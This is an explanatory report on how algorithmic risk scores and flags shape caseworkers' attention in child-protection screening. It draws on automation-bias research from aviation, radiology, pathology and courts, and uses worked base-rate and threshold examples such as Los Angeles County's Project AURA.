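# Designing AI decision support that keeps caseworkers' attention on the whole caseload

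## What are flags in casework, and what does it mean to keep attention wide?

Casework is the part of public administration in which officials decide about one person or one family at a time. A child-protection agency decides whether to look into a report that a child may be in danger, and what to do if the report is true. A benefits agency decides who qualifies for a payment and which claims need a second check. Both kinds of agency receive more cases than their staff can examine closely, and many now use software to flag some of them. A flag marks a case or person for attention, usually because a score has passed a threshold. An unflagged case is one the system did not mark, which does not mean that anyone knows it to be safe.

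### One referral, from the first call to closure

In an invented case, a teacher calls a county hotline about Daniel, who is seven. He has come to school hungry three mornings this week, and he told her that he looks after his two-year-old sister, Mia, at night while their mother works. The mother has a new boyfriend. The teacher has met him once and felt uneasy, though she can't say why.

Procedures differ from place to place. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the steps below, which are those of a large county in the western United States. The hotline worker writes down the teacher's account and creates a referral, a report that a child may be at risk, which the agency must decide whether to investigate. A supervisor reads it first. If the teacher had seen an infant locked in a car, the supervisor would have sent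 the referral straight to a duty caseworker or the police. If she had only wanted information, the supervisor would have directed her to another office. Daniel's referral fits neither case, and it qualifies for a screening team because a child under six lives in the home. Roughly a quarter of hotline calls meet none of the criteria for a team, and the supervisor decides those with a colleague.

The team consists of a facilitator and up to three caseworkers, who screen referrals several times a month in addition to their main job. They meet for one hour and discuss up to four referrals, so a full agenda leaves about fifteen minutes for each. They read the hotline narrative, the record of earlier referrals, and any criminal or court history. They then either screen the referral out, which closes it without an investigation, or screen it in, which sends it for one. This county has two tracks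 for screened-in referrals, an informal Family Assessment Response and a formal High Risk Assessment, and the team also decides whether a caseworker must see the child within three days or five. If the hour runs out, the remaining referrals go to the facilitator, who decides them alone on busy days.

Suppose the team screens Daniel's referral in. An intake caseworker visits, talks to the children and the adults, and has 60 days to decide on a response. On the formal track she must also make a finding, and a finding against an adult usually puts that person on a state registry, which can bar them from certain jobs. The agency might offer services, such as help with night-time childcare. In a worse case it might ask a court to remove the children. Eventually someone judges that the family no longer needs the agency and closes the file.

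Agencies can use software at nearly every one of these points. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) is the part of the US health department responsible for child welfare, and its *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) lists where agencies use or could use predictive models. At the hotline, a model can score the referral for the screening team. During an investigation, it can draw a supervisor's attention to particular open cases. While a family receives services at home, it can monitor the case. It can also help managers divide work among staff and choose files for quality review. FREOPP, a think tank that argues for these models, reports that Los Angeles County uses one to support supervisors during investigations and that Idaho uses one both at intake and in supervision. File reviews can also be blind, meaning that the reviewer does not know whether or how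 the software marked the case.

### Checklists, scores, flags and prompts

Agencies were rating families long before they had predictive models. The most common instrument in American child protection, according to Haim and Vaithianathan, is still Structured Decision Making, a set of forms used at several stages between the first report and closure. The worker answers standard questions, the form adds or deducts points for each answer, and the total gives a risk rating. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* lists some of the risk assessment's questions, such as whether the family has been involved with child welfare before, whether the main caretaker has a drug, alcohol or mental health problem, and whether the children are medically fragile. None of these questions covers a concern like a teacher's unease about a boyfriend. The answers place the family in one of four categories: low, medium,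 high or intensive.

Such a form is meant to lead two workers with the same facts to the same conclusion. Emily Bosk and Megan Feely, two social work researchers, reviewed policies and interviewed caseworkers and supervisors in two states. In one state, the legislature had made the assessment mandatory, and the agency used the result in place of clinical judgement. Some workers there changed their answers until the form produced the category they already thought right. In the other state, workers filled in the form every time and then mostly ignored it. UConn Today reports that the developers had meant the score to be used alongside professional judgement but never explained how to combine the two. Interviews in two states don't establish how common either pattern is, but they show that workers can't follow the instruction "use it together with your judgement" without being told how. Agencies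 give much the same advice about the newer tools.

In its brief, ACF describes the manual forms as slow to complete, open to human error and of minimal predictive accuracy. The agency is arguing for a replacement, so its criticism warrants some caution. In its funding notice for pilot projects, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), it makes the milder claim that many manual tools seem to predict poorly and that there is too little evidence about whether they work.

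The replacement is usually a risk score, a number that ranks a person or family by the predicted chance of a stated outcome. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the outcome is removal of the child from home within 24 months. That is a decision by the authorities, and it is not the same thing as abuse. The developers fitted the model to about 221,500 records from 2010 to 2014, each record pairing one child with one referral, and gave it 460 inputs. The method is logistic regression, which works like this:

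$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots)}}$$

Each $x$ is a fact from the database, such as the number of earlier allegations, and each $b$ is the weight on that fact. The sum in the exponent can be any number, and the formula turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. LASSO, the variant used here, penalizes large weights, which pushes the weights of less useful inputs towards zero.

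The model is more like the old checklist than one might expect from the term "machine learning", because both add up weighted facts. They differ in where the weights and answers come from. Structured Decision Making uses the same weights across many states and counties, usually without a local check, and relies on what the worker enters. The county's model uses weights derived from past cases in that county and others in the state, and draws its inputs from records the agency already holds. It scores 76.2 percent on a standard measure of ranking accuracy, which means that when one child whom the authorities later removed and one whom they did not are chosen at random, the model gives the removed child the higher risk about three times in four.

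The facilitator sees a number from 1 to 20, a colour from green to red and a category from "very low" to "very high". The designers deliberately left out the current referral, so the number doesn't reflect the allegation the team is considering. Most of the model's predictive power comes from the household's earlier contact with child welfare. Daniel's family has one old referral, which the county screened out. If the family's score is 4, in green, it would be 4 whether the teacher had described a missed breakfast or a broken arm. FREOPP notes that many other tools also use details from the new report.

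An agency turns a score into a flag by setting a threshold. If the threshold is 17, a family that scores 17 gets a red banner and a family that scores 16 gets nothing, although the two scores hardly differ. An alert is the message that delivers the flag, or any other finding, to a practitioner. Some systems also attach a recommendation or a default action, and a practitioner's decision against it is an override. ACF's notice requires grant recipients to plan how they will set and evaluate their thresholds, with opportunities for clinical overrides.

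A flag can last only as long as the meeting, but a label is a category, such as "high risk", that stays with a person and shapes later decisions. If a caseworker copies the dashboard's category into the notes about Daniel's mother, it may end up in her next referral, and by then nobody may remember what it measured.

Other kinds of support need not rate anyone. A check prompt only gives the practitioner a fact, a gap or a question to look into. For Daniel's referral, it might read: "The caller mentions an adult who is not in the household record. Who is he?" or "No visit to the two-year-old is on file since March." The practitioner still has to find the answer. A file summary condenses a long record into a short text. Producing it means choosing what to keep, and a team with fifteen minutes may never open the full record.

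### Wide attention, and why agencies must ration it

Attention can be wide in two senses. The first is across cases, meaning that unflagged cases still get a proper look. This look can be brief, as long as someone reads the account and the history and can give a reason for the decision other than the absence of a flag.

Suppose a county receives 1,000 referrals and a bad outcome follows in 50 of them. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, is 5 percent. The system flags 100 cases, and the outcome occurs in 20 of them, so its positive predictive value (the share of flagged cases in which the outcome occurs) is 20 percent. That is four times the base rate, so the flag is informative. But 80 of the 100 flagged cases are false alarms, and 30 of the 50 bad outcomes occur among the 900 cases the system doesn't flag.

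The second sense of keeping attention wide is weighing facts within a case that the model leaves out. In Daniel's case, these are the nights alone, the hunger and the boyfriend. If the team screens out his referral because the dashboard is green, and he is in danger, it makes an omission error, which means it misses a problem because the system did not point to it. A team makes a commission error when it acts on a wrong output although other evidence contradicts it. An example would be opening a formal investigation into a family with a long history and a score of 19 over a bruise that hospital records fully explain. Experiments have studied automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the other evidence warrants, which can produce either error.

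Caseworkers are often aware of what a score leaves out. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) draws on verbatim transcripts of their discussions. When their decision differed from the score, they attributed the difference to the algorithm's overemphasis on history and certain risk factors and to its lack of contextual knowledge. This offers some reassurance about their attention within a case, though people can come up with such explanations after they have made up their minds.

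Agencies receive too many referrals to examine everything with equal care. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the annual federal figures, puts referrals in fiscal year 2024 at 4.365 million, of which agencies screened in 47.1 percent. The Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* reports 4.399 million referrals for the year before, with 47.5 percent screened in. Agencies are also short of staff. In Missouri, KBIA's *Missouri task force seeks clearer standards for deciding when children are safe* (2026) puts annual turnover among frontline workers at 40 percent. State law gives these workers three hours to respond to an emergency and 24 hours for most other reports.

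Even with enough staff, it would be wrong to investigate everyone, because an investigation burdens a family and often stigmatizes it. Haim and Vaithianathan also point out that teachers, doctors and others with a legal duty to report may report even the faintest hint of trouble to protect themselves from liability. In the county they studied, people with this duty made 74 percent of the reports.

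Some cases must therefore get more time than others, and any tool that moves time towards one case takes it from another. In a one-hour meeting with four referrals, spending half an hour on a flagged case leaves ten minutes for each of the other three. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the flag is right and whether ten minutes is enough to notice, for example, that a seven-year-old is in charge of a toddler at night.

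### Federal pilots in 2026

More American agencies are about to face this trade-off. StateScoop reported that only a handful had adopted predictive models by December 2025, when ACF held a roundtable to encourage others. ACF published its brief on 5 March 2026, and on 28 May ACF (2026) offered $6 million for pilots. The funding notice allowed for ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000, and its list of desired uses included hotline decisions and flagging high-risk cases during investigations. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026), dated 13 August, lists the recipients as the District of Columbia, Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each gets roughly $600,000 for a three-year project expected to start on 30 September, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in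 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Some proposals concern foster placements or paperwork, so not all the projects will flag families. Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026) describes one that will, a platform that is meant to help staff prioritise cases and to identify children at higher risk "before a crisis occurs". Alex Adams, who heads ACF, told StateScoop that all the projects focus on "decision support, not decision making".

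## How does a flag change what a person looks at?

People who call a tool "decision support" assume that practitioners examine each case much as they would without it. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested this assumption on people who watch for problems with a computer's help, mostly students using flight simulators, pilots, radiologists and other doctors. Separate studies cover judges. This evidence suggests what to expect in a child-protection or benefits agency, but hardly any of it comes from casework.

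### Acting on an alarm and relying on its silence

Omission errors and commission errors come from different habits, though people often blame both on too much trust in the computer. In 2004, the human-factors researcher Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting because a warning has appeared, from reliance, which means taking no action because the system indicates that all is well. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) point out in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance leads to omission errors.

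The two habits can develop separately. In the invented county with 1,000 referrals, a worker who could see every outcome would learn to doubt the flags, which are wrong four times in five, and to rely on the absence of a flag, which is right about 97 times in 100. Both lessons are reasonable, but the second leads her to miss 30 of the 50 bad outcomes. Alberdi and colleagues call this "normative reliance" because a rational person would learn it from experience with a good tool.

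Reliance can cause a miss in two ways, which Alberdi and colleagues call reduced search and a raised threshold. In reduced search, the person searches less. The team might see the low score for Daniel's family and never open the old referral. With a raised threshold, the person may search just as hard but want stronger evidence before acting. The team might read about the mother's boyfriend and decide that an uneasy feeling isn't enough, although it would have been enough without the score. A rule that makes people look for longer helps only with reduced search.

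Commission errors also have more than one explanation. Someone who follows a wrong instruction may never have checked it, or may have seen the contrary evidence and given it too little weight.

### The flight-monitoring experiments

The psychologist Linda Skitka, with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, ran the best-known early experiment. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students each completed eight trials on a simplified flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always right.

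The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the map or a gauge contradicted each one. Almost a quarter of these students followed all six.

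The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the others, because they did better on the 88 events that it handled properly. Students without the aid did better only on the events where it failed. The abstract of the published paper, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), gives a different impression because it reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it.

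These students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. It announced 94 percent of events, but on average they guessed 81 percent. Students who agreed that the aid let them hand off responsibility for the tasks made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka then tested four remedies on another 144 students. Working in pairs made no measurable difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" next to every instruction or telling students during training that they must check each one. Teaching students about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after normal training, but had no effect on omission errors. A likely reason is that an instruction on the screen reminds trained people to check it, whereas nothing reminds them to look for an event that the aid misses.

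The result for pairs is relevant to screening teams, where several people read the same dashboard. The two situations are only loosely comparable, though, because the second student also had multiplication problems to solve.

Professional pilots made both kinds of error too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this didn't significantly change how well they did. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, so it may reflect the kind of person who feels accountable.

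These pilots also tended to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that had not been there. This is close to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a conclusion and passing over evidence against it. A team that has seen a score of 19 may search a family's history for whatever would explain it. If people also remember supporting facts that weren't there, their written reasons won't reliably show what they looked at.

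### Cancers that the software did not mark

Radiology provided the first large body of evidence from experts doing their own work. From the late 1990s, clinics in the United States used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Radiologists were meant to examine the images first, then check the marks for anything they had missed.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of which contained cancer. The readers could see the software's output and decided whether to recall each patient for more tests. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the output was wrong for half of the cancers. The results surprised them, so they asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the output. On average, the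 readers with CAD recalled a smaller share of the patients who had cancer. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had failed to mark.

The design makes such failures more common than they would be in a clinic, and differences between the two groups of readers might explain part of the gap. But complacency doesn't explain the gap well. In their 2009 review, Alberdi and colleagues report that the effect could occur even when readers said they mistrusted the tool. They also found that CAD reduced errors for some readers on some cases and increased them for others, which an average over all readers and cases can hide.

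*Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a 2015 study of routine practice that covered 271 radiologists at 66 American facilities and more than 300,000 patients. The study found no benefit from CAD and significantly lower sensitivity when radiologists used it. By then, American clinics used the software in more than 70 percent of screening exams.

In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) note that marks drawn on a mammogram capture attention, which may worsen over-reliance, and that they cover tissue the reader might need to see. They tested a written message beside the image instead.

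### Eye-tracking studies of newer tools

CAD of that generation is obsolete, but the same problem has appeared with current AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* covers a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that on these cases they fixated less and for shorter periods. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, appears to describe the same study, with ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme who had a median of 14 years' experience. The eye movements are good evidence that readers searched less. They don't rule out that readers also raised their threshold, since a reader who has already decided that a case is clear will also stop looking.

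AI support can improve accuracy while narrowing attention. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues compared mammogram reading with and without an AI system. According to HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography* (2025), the 12 radiologists, from ten institutions, were more accurate with the AI. They also spent longer on the regions that contained lesions and covered less of the breast overall. This may be a good tradeoff for a radiologist who has one question to answer about one image, but it would be a worse one for a caseworker if the part she skipped contained a different kind of problem from the one the software predicts.

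Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, got the opposite result with chest X-rays. Three radiologists read 180 films, once with boxes around suspected lesions and once without. When a box was correct, they reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, spent 4.9 seconds longer on the film and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. All three read the films with boxes first, so some of the extra looking may be because the films were new to them.

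The readers in this small study also differed from one another. Twelve of the films showed a lesion but had no box. One radiologist judged eight of these correctly without the software and only two when boxes were in use. The other two radiologists did slightly better in the session with boxes. The radiologist whose score fell was also the most accurate of the three on films with a correct box, at 99 percent. An agency that judged its staff by how well they handled correct flags might rate such a person as its best user of the system.

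False alarms take up attention even when nobody acts on them. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy*, tracked the eyes of nine senior endoscopists during 42 live procedures, with software that draws boxes around suspected growths. The software drew 817 false boxes, or 2.77 per minute as the doctors withdrew the scope, and 65 percent of them attracted the doctor's gaze. The median box stayed on the screen for about a quarter of a second and held attention for 1.1 seconds, which adds up to roughly two seconds of every minute. The live procedures had no comparison group, so some of those glances might have happened anyway. In a companion experiment with recorded video, however, the false boxes pulled gaze closer to where they appeared than it had been without them. The distraction had no visible effect on whether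 the doctors saw real lesions, since their eyes reached 98 percent of them without the software and 99 percent with it.

### Anchoring on a number

A caseworker's dashboard usually shows a number, which can anchor her judgment. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. A caseworker can consider all the evidence, disagree with the number and still end up closer to it than if she hadn't seen it.

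Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice:

$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

Here $I$ is the person's initial estimate, $A$ is the advice and $F$ is the final estimate. If a doctor's estimate is 20, the software's is 40 and the doctor settles on 30, then $w$ is 0.5. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means she adopted it completely.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this on 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years in the field. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI was a real model and was accurate on about half the images. On a version of the measure bounded between 0 and 1, the experts averaged 0.51. In a statistical model of their final answers, their own earlier estimate had a weight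 of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. They relied less on the AI's advice when it was poor, but it still influenced their answers.

A weight near one half can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates is often sensible. In this experiment, the AI reduced the experts' average error. But in 38 of 560 judgements, or about 7 percent, an expert who had been on the correct side of a clinical threshold moved to the wrong side along with the AI. In another 29, correct advice led the expert to fix a wrong first answer. The AI therefore overturned more correct judgements than wrong ones at this threshold.

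Both figures may overstate the AI's influence, because no group made a second estimate without it, and experts who look at a difficult image twice sometimes change their minds unaided. The 7 percent is in line with the 6 to 11 percent that Rosbach and colleagues report for earlier medical studies.

### Time pressure, workload and experience

The pathology experts made half of their estimates against a ten-second countdown. They switched from right to wrong equally often with and without it, 19 times each, but the switches under time pressure left them further from the truth, by an average of 28 percentage points compared with 19. They also gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure, 0.48 compared with 0.41. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people under time pressure depended more on automation and another in which people depended on it less. They also acknowledge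 that a countdown is a poor imitation of a heavy caseload.

Flags can add to the workload. AuntMinnie reports that readers in the 2026 mammography study spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more AI marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. Alberdi and colleagues argue that dismissing false marks leaves less time for the rest of the image, so the software can cause a person to miss something even if they distrust all its marks. Frequent false alarms can also lead people to dismiss correct alarms, which is known as alert fatigue.

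Experience helps somewhat. In the pathology experiment, experts with more years in the field relied less on the AI, but a median of 14 years' experience did not protect the NHS readers. Pathology experts who had felt sure of their unaided answers also relied less on the AI. Those who felt confident while using it relied on it more, so confidence isn't a good sign of independent judgement once the AI's number is on the screen.

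Having a stake in the task may affect participants more than their years of service. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they knew little about and had no stake in, such as guessing whether a defendant would reoffend. Three used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The thirteen studies differ in many other ways, so they can't prove that motivation is the cause, but they are a good reason not to apply the students' error rates to professionals.

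### Judges and risk scores

Judges' work resembles casework more closely than flying or radiology does. Judges decide about people, have information that the software lacks, and in many American courts are given a risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research in *Man and Machine* and conclude that it doesn't suggest over-reliance.

The strongest study cited is a 1,891-case randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score used in pretrial release decisions. Judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70 percent of the time, but their false positive and false negative rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see it. Other studies found that judges often overrode recommendations. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence fell over time, though one might have expected judges to grow dependent on it.

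The review also suggests that people's attention can be narrow even without software. In one study, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people who faced minor charges and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. In an experiment on bail decisions, a simple two-factor rule best described the decisions of three-quarters of the participants. A score could broaden what people who decide this way consider.

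Judges who often override an algorithm may still be looking at the wrong things. In one study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, and they were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or violent charges. The judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address is a weak predictor of misconduct.

This is evidence against the strongest claims about automation bias, but it has limits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature exhaustively, and the good studies cover a few tools in a few places, nearly all of them American. The studies also measure decisions, not attention. A judge has to hear every defendant on the list, whatever the score, so studies of courts show a good deal about compliance but much less about what happens to cases that a system does not flag and nobody has to open.

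### What should carry over to casework

Feedback is the main difference between casework and most of these settings. About half of the cancers that mammography detects are visible in hindsight on earlier images, so a radiologist can often go back and see what she missed. A screening team has no equivalent. If it screens out Daniel's referral and nobody calls again, the agency learns nothing more about him, so the green score will seem right to the team whether or not he is safe.

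Reliance on low scores and missing flags should therefore carry over from medicine to casework, where it may be harder to correct. Alberdi and colleagues found that people lean more on a computer, even one they don't trust, when a case is uncertain and they lack better sources. Many referrals meet both conditions. The risk also depends on where the agency uses the tool. A screening team discusses each referral on its agenda, so if its members search less, they would open fewer of the records. When software picks out open cases for a supervisor, she may not look at the unflagged ones at all.

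Anchoring should carry over too, because the team sees a number early, has about fifteen minutes and can't look up the right answer. The effect may be weaker than in pathology, where the expert and the AI estimated the same quantity on the same scale. A risk score of 4 doesn't translate directly into a decision to investigate.

Confirmation bias is likely to be a bigger problem in casework than the laboratory evidence alone suggests, because a long family history contains something to support almost any score. An investigator who spends weeks with a flagged family will probably find something wrong, and she won't have examined an unflagged family as closely for comparison.

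Commission errors look easier to limit, at least when a worker has time to check and the authority to disagree. A wrong flag directs her to a case whose facts may contradict the flag. The finding that moving boxes capture gaze is the least likely to apply to caseworkers, since a coloured banner on a dashboard stays still and nobody has to react to it within a second.

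## How much can a flag say about one family, and what does it miss?

If people look harder at flagged cases and less hard at the rest, the effect on children depends on how many of the children in danger are in each group. We can work this out from four counts. True positives (TP) are flagged cases in which harm occurs, and false positives (FP) are flagged cases in which it doesn't. False negatives (FN) are unflagged cases in which harm occurs, and true negatives (TN) are unflagged cases in which it doesn't.

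$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{positive predictive value} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

$$\text{rate of harm among unflagged cases} = \frac{FN}{FN+TN}$$

Sensitivity is the share of harmed children whom the system flags. Suppose a county receives 10,000 referrals and serious harm follows in 300 of them. The system flags 1,000 referrals, including 120 of the 300.

| | Harm | No harm | Total |
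|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |
| Unflagged | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

A flagged case has a 12 percent chance of harm and an unflagged case has a 2 percent chance, so the flag separates the two groups well. Yet 180 of the 300 harmed children are in unflagged cases, because the unflagged group is nine times as large.

The false alarms are partly a result of how rare harm is. Even a perfect model that flagged 1,000 of these referrals could be right about only 300 of them. Munro (2004), in *A simpler way to understand the results of risk assessment instruments*, applied one screening instrument to two populations to show how much the base rate matters. The instrument had a sensitivity of 69 percent and a specificity (the share of non-abusive families that it correctly clears) of 74 percent. Among families already referred to an agency, where Munro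 assumed that 40 percent were abusive, 64 percent of its positive results would be right. In the general population, with an assumed rate of 4 in 1,000, only about 1 percent would be. (The article prints 0.12 for this last figure, but its own counts, 3 out of 262, give 0.011.)

Professionals find it hard to judge how likely a positive result is to be right. In one of Munro's examples, 20 percent of families are abusive, and the instrument has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 80 percent. The chance that a positive result is right is 53 percent, but most doctors given such problems answer between 70 and 90 percent. The problem is much easier with counts. Of 100 families, 18 of the 20 abusive ones test positive, and so do 16 of the other 80, so 18 of the 34 positive results are right. Munro thinks statistical tools are probably more accurate than unaided judgement, but she advises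 practitioners to treat each result as a hypothesis to test.

A caseworker can test a flag's estimate for one family by adding facts the model didn't have. If Daniel's referral is unflagged in this county, the odds of harm are 2 to 98 before anyone reads the teacher's account. If, within the unflagged group, accounts like hers are seven times as common among harmed children as among the others, the odds rise to 14 to 98. That is one chance in eight, slightly higher than for the average flagged case. The ratio of seven is invented, but a single fact that strong would offset the lack of a flag.

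### Project AURA and the choice of threshold

Los Angeles County's child-protection department encountered the problem of false alarms in Project AURA (Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment), a risk score it developed with the software company SAS. The Chronicle of Social Change's *Uncharted Waters* describes how SAS built the score from reports made about families in the six months before a child died, nearly died or suffered another critical incident in 2011 or 2012. The score ran from 1 to 1,000 and drew on earlier referrals, police contact, mental health records and histories of drug and alcohol use. SAS then scored reports from 2013, whose outcomes were already known. About 4,000 reports scored 900 or more, and in 171 of these a child suffered a critical incident within six months. These 171 made up 76 percent of all such incidents.

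Michael Nash, who ran the county's Office of Child Protection, gave the county's own account in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics* (2017). He reported 171 correct detections and 3,829 false positives, a positive predictive value of 4.3 percent. He warned that so many false positives could overwhelm the system, and he criticized SAS for keeping its method secret. The department dropped the project.

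Nash defined the false positives as children "who were not at risk for a negative outcome", but the test showed only that no such outcome had followed within six months. *No Risk in Trying New Approaches to Finding Children Most in Danger* (2016), a column by a supporter of AURA, notes that some of these families had a critical event later.

It was also easy to make the opposite mistake. In KPCC's *Can an algorithm predict child abuse?*, a county official is reported as saying that the algorithm accurately identified the most serious cases 76 percent of the time. A listener could take this to mean that 76 of every 100 flagged children suffered serious abuse, when the figure for AURA's events was about 4. (KPCC also gives the threshold as 800, not 900.)

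If 171 events were 76 percent of the total, there were about 225 in all. Even a perfect model that flagged 4,000 reports would have had a positive predictive value of only 5.6 percent. Most of AURA's false positives came from the decision to flag so many reports, and a better model flagging the same number could have prevented few of them.

The tool would have looked very different with a higher threshold. In the 2016 column, the top 1, 10 and 20 percent of scores accounted for 57, 76 and 83 percent of events, respectively. The counts below are estimates that assume the 4,000 reports were the top 10 percent.

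| Reports flagged | Events caught | Positive predictive value | Additional flags per additional event caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (top 1%) | 128 | 32% | 3 |
| 4,000 (top 10%) | 171 | 4.3% | 84 |
| 8,000 (top 20%) | 187 | 2.3% | 250 |

The last column is the most useful for setting a threshold, because an average over all flags hides how little the last few thousand add. A threshold at the top 1 percent would have produced a manageable list in which about one report in three preceded a tragedy, but it would have missed 97 of the 225 events. These figures come from the vendor's test on old records, and outsiders could not examine the model.

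Other uses of such scores produced even more flags. The Chronicle of Social Change reported that, according to the department's director, the algorithm marked 11,000 of 36,000 cases as high risk in another AURA analysis. At that rate, a worker with 30 cases would have about nine marked high risk. According to the newsletter 17sog (2026), an Illinois tool gave more than 4,100 children a 90 percent or greater chance of death or serious injury.

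### When the extra attention pays for itself

Suppose that without flags, staff in the invented county detect half of the 300 cases of serious harm, or 150. With flags, they look harder at flagged cases and detect 70 percent of the harm there, finding 84 children instead of 60. They look less carefully at unflagged cases and detect 35 percent of the harm there, finding 63 children instead of 90. In total, the agency finds 147 children, three fewer than without flags, even though the flag works as designed.

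In general, let $s$ be the sensitivity, $g$ the rise in the detection rate among flagged cases and $l$ the fall among unflagged ones. The agency finds more harmed children than before only if

$$s\,g > (1-s)\,l \qquad \text{or, equivalently,} \qquad \frac{l}{g} < \frac{s}{1-s}$$

At a sensitivity of 40 percent, the right-hand side is two-thirds, so a gain of 20 percentage points among flagged cases can make up for a loss of up to 13.3 points among the rest.

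This condition doesn't include the positive predictive value, so an agency can raise that value and still make matters worse. If the county flagged only 200 referrals and caught 60 harmed children, the positive predictive value would rise from 12 to 30 percent. But the sensitivity would fall to 20 percent, and a 20-point gain would then offset a loss of only 5 points. AURA's sensitivity of 76 percent would allow a loss of about three points for every point gained, but staff might not have been able to look much harder at each of the 4,000 flagged reports.

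Lost time alone may not do much damage. If staff normally spend 15 minutes on a referral, giving each flagged case another 30 minutes takes only 3 minutes and 20 seconds from each unflagged one. A larger loss could come from staff treating the absence of a flag as a sign that a case is safe. In the 2026 mammography study, readers' median sensitivity fell by 32 points when the AI missed the cancer. Reviewing referrals differs from reading mammograms, but that result makes a 15-point fall seem possible for caseworkers. An agency that keeps staff looking at unflagged cases could get most of the benefit of flags with little loss.

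The condition gives equal weight to every child found. It also leaves out the burden of extra scrutiny on the 880 flagged families in which no serious harm occurs.

### Predicting an agency's decision instead of harm

The invented county knows which children came to harm. A real model has to predict something in the agency's records, and this is often a decision by officials. What "high risk" means depends heavily on which decision the developers choose. Nash cites a 2014 validation study of California's Structured Decision Making risk assessment, which followed families for 18 months:

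| Risk level | New investigation | Substantiated maltreatment | Child removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16.9% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 31.3% | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| High | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.8% |
| Very high | 49.4% | 22.9% | 13.4% |

A caseworker who reads "high risk" could have any of these outcomes in mind, or none of them.

After AURA, Los Angeles built a separate model that predicts whether a child will enter foster care within 24 months of a referral. In *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2022) report how it performed on past records when it flagged the top 10 percent of investigations. Of the flagged children, 56.9 percent entered foster care, compared with 9 percent of the others, and the flagged group contained 40.8 percent of all the children who did. The share flagged and the sensitivity are almost the same as in the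 invented county, but the positive predictive value is nearly five times as high, mainly because 13.8 percent of the investigated children entered foster care, whereas serious harm follows only 3 percent of the invented referrals. A supervisor would be badly mistaken to read the 56.9 percent as a flagged child's chance of serious injury, because it measures entry into foster care.

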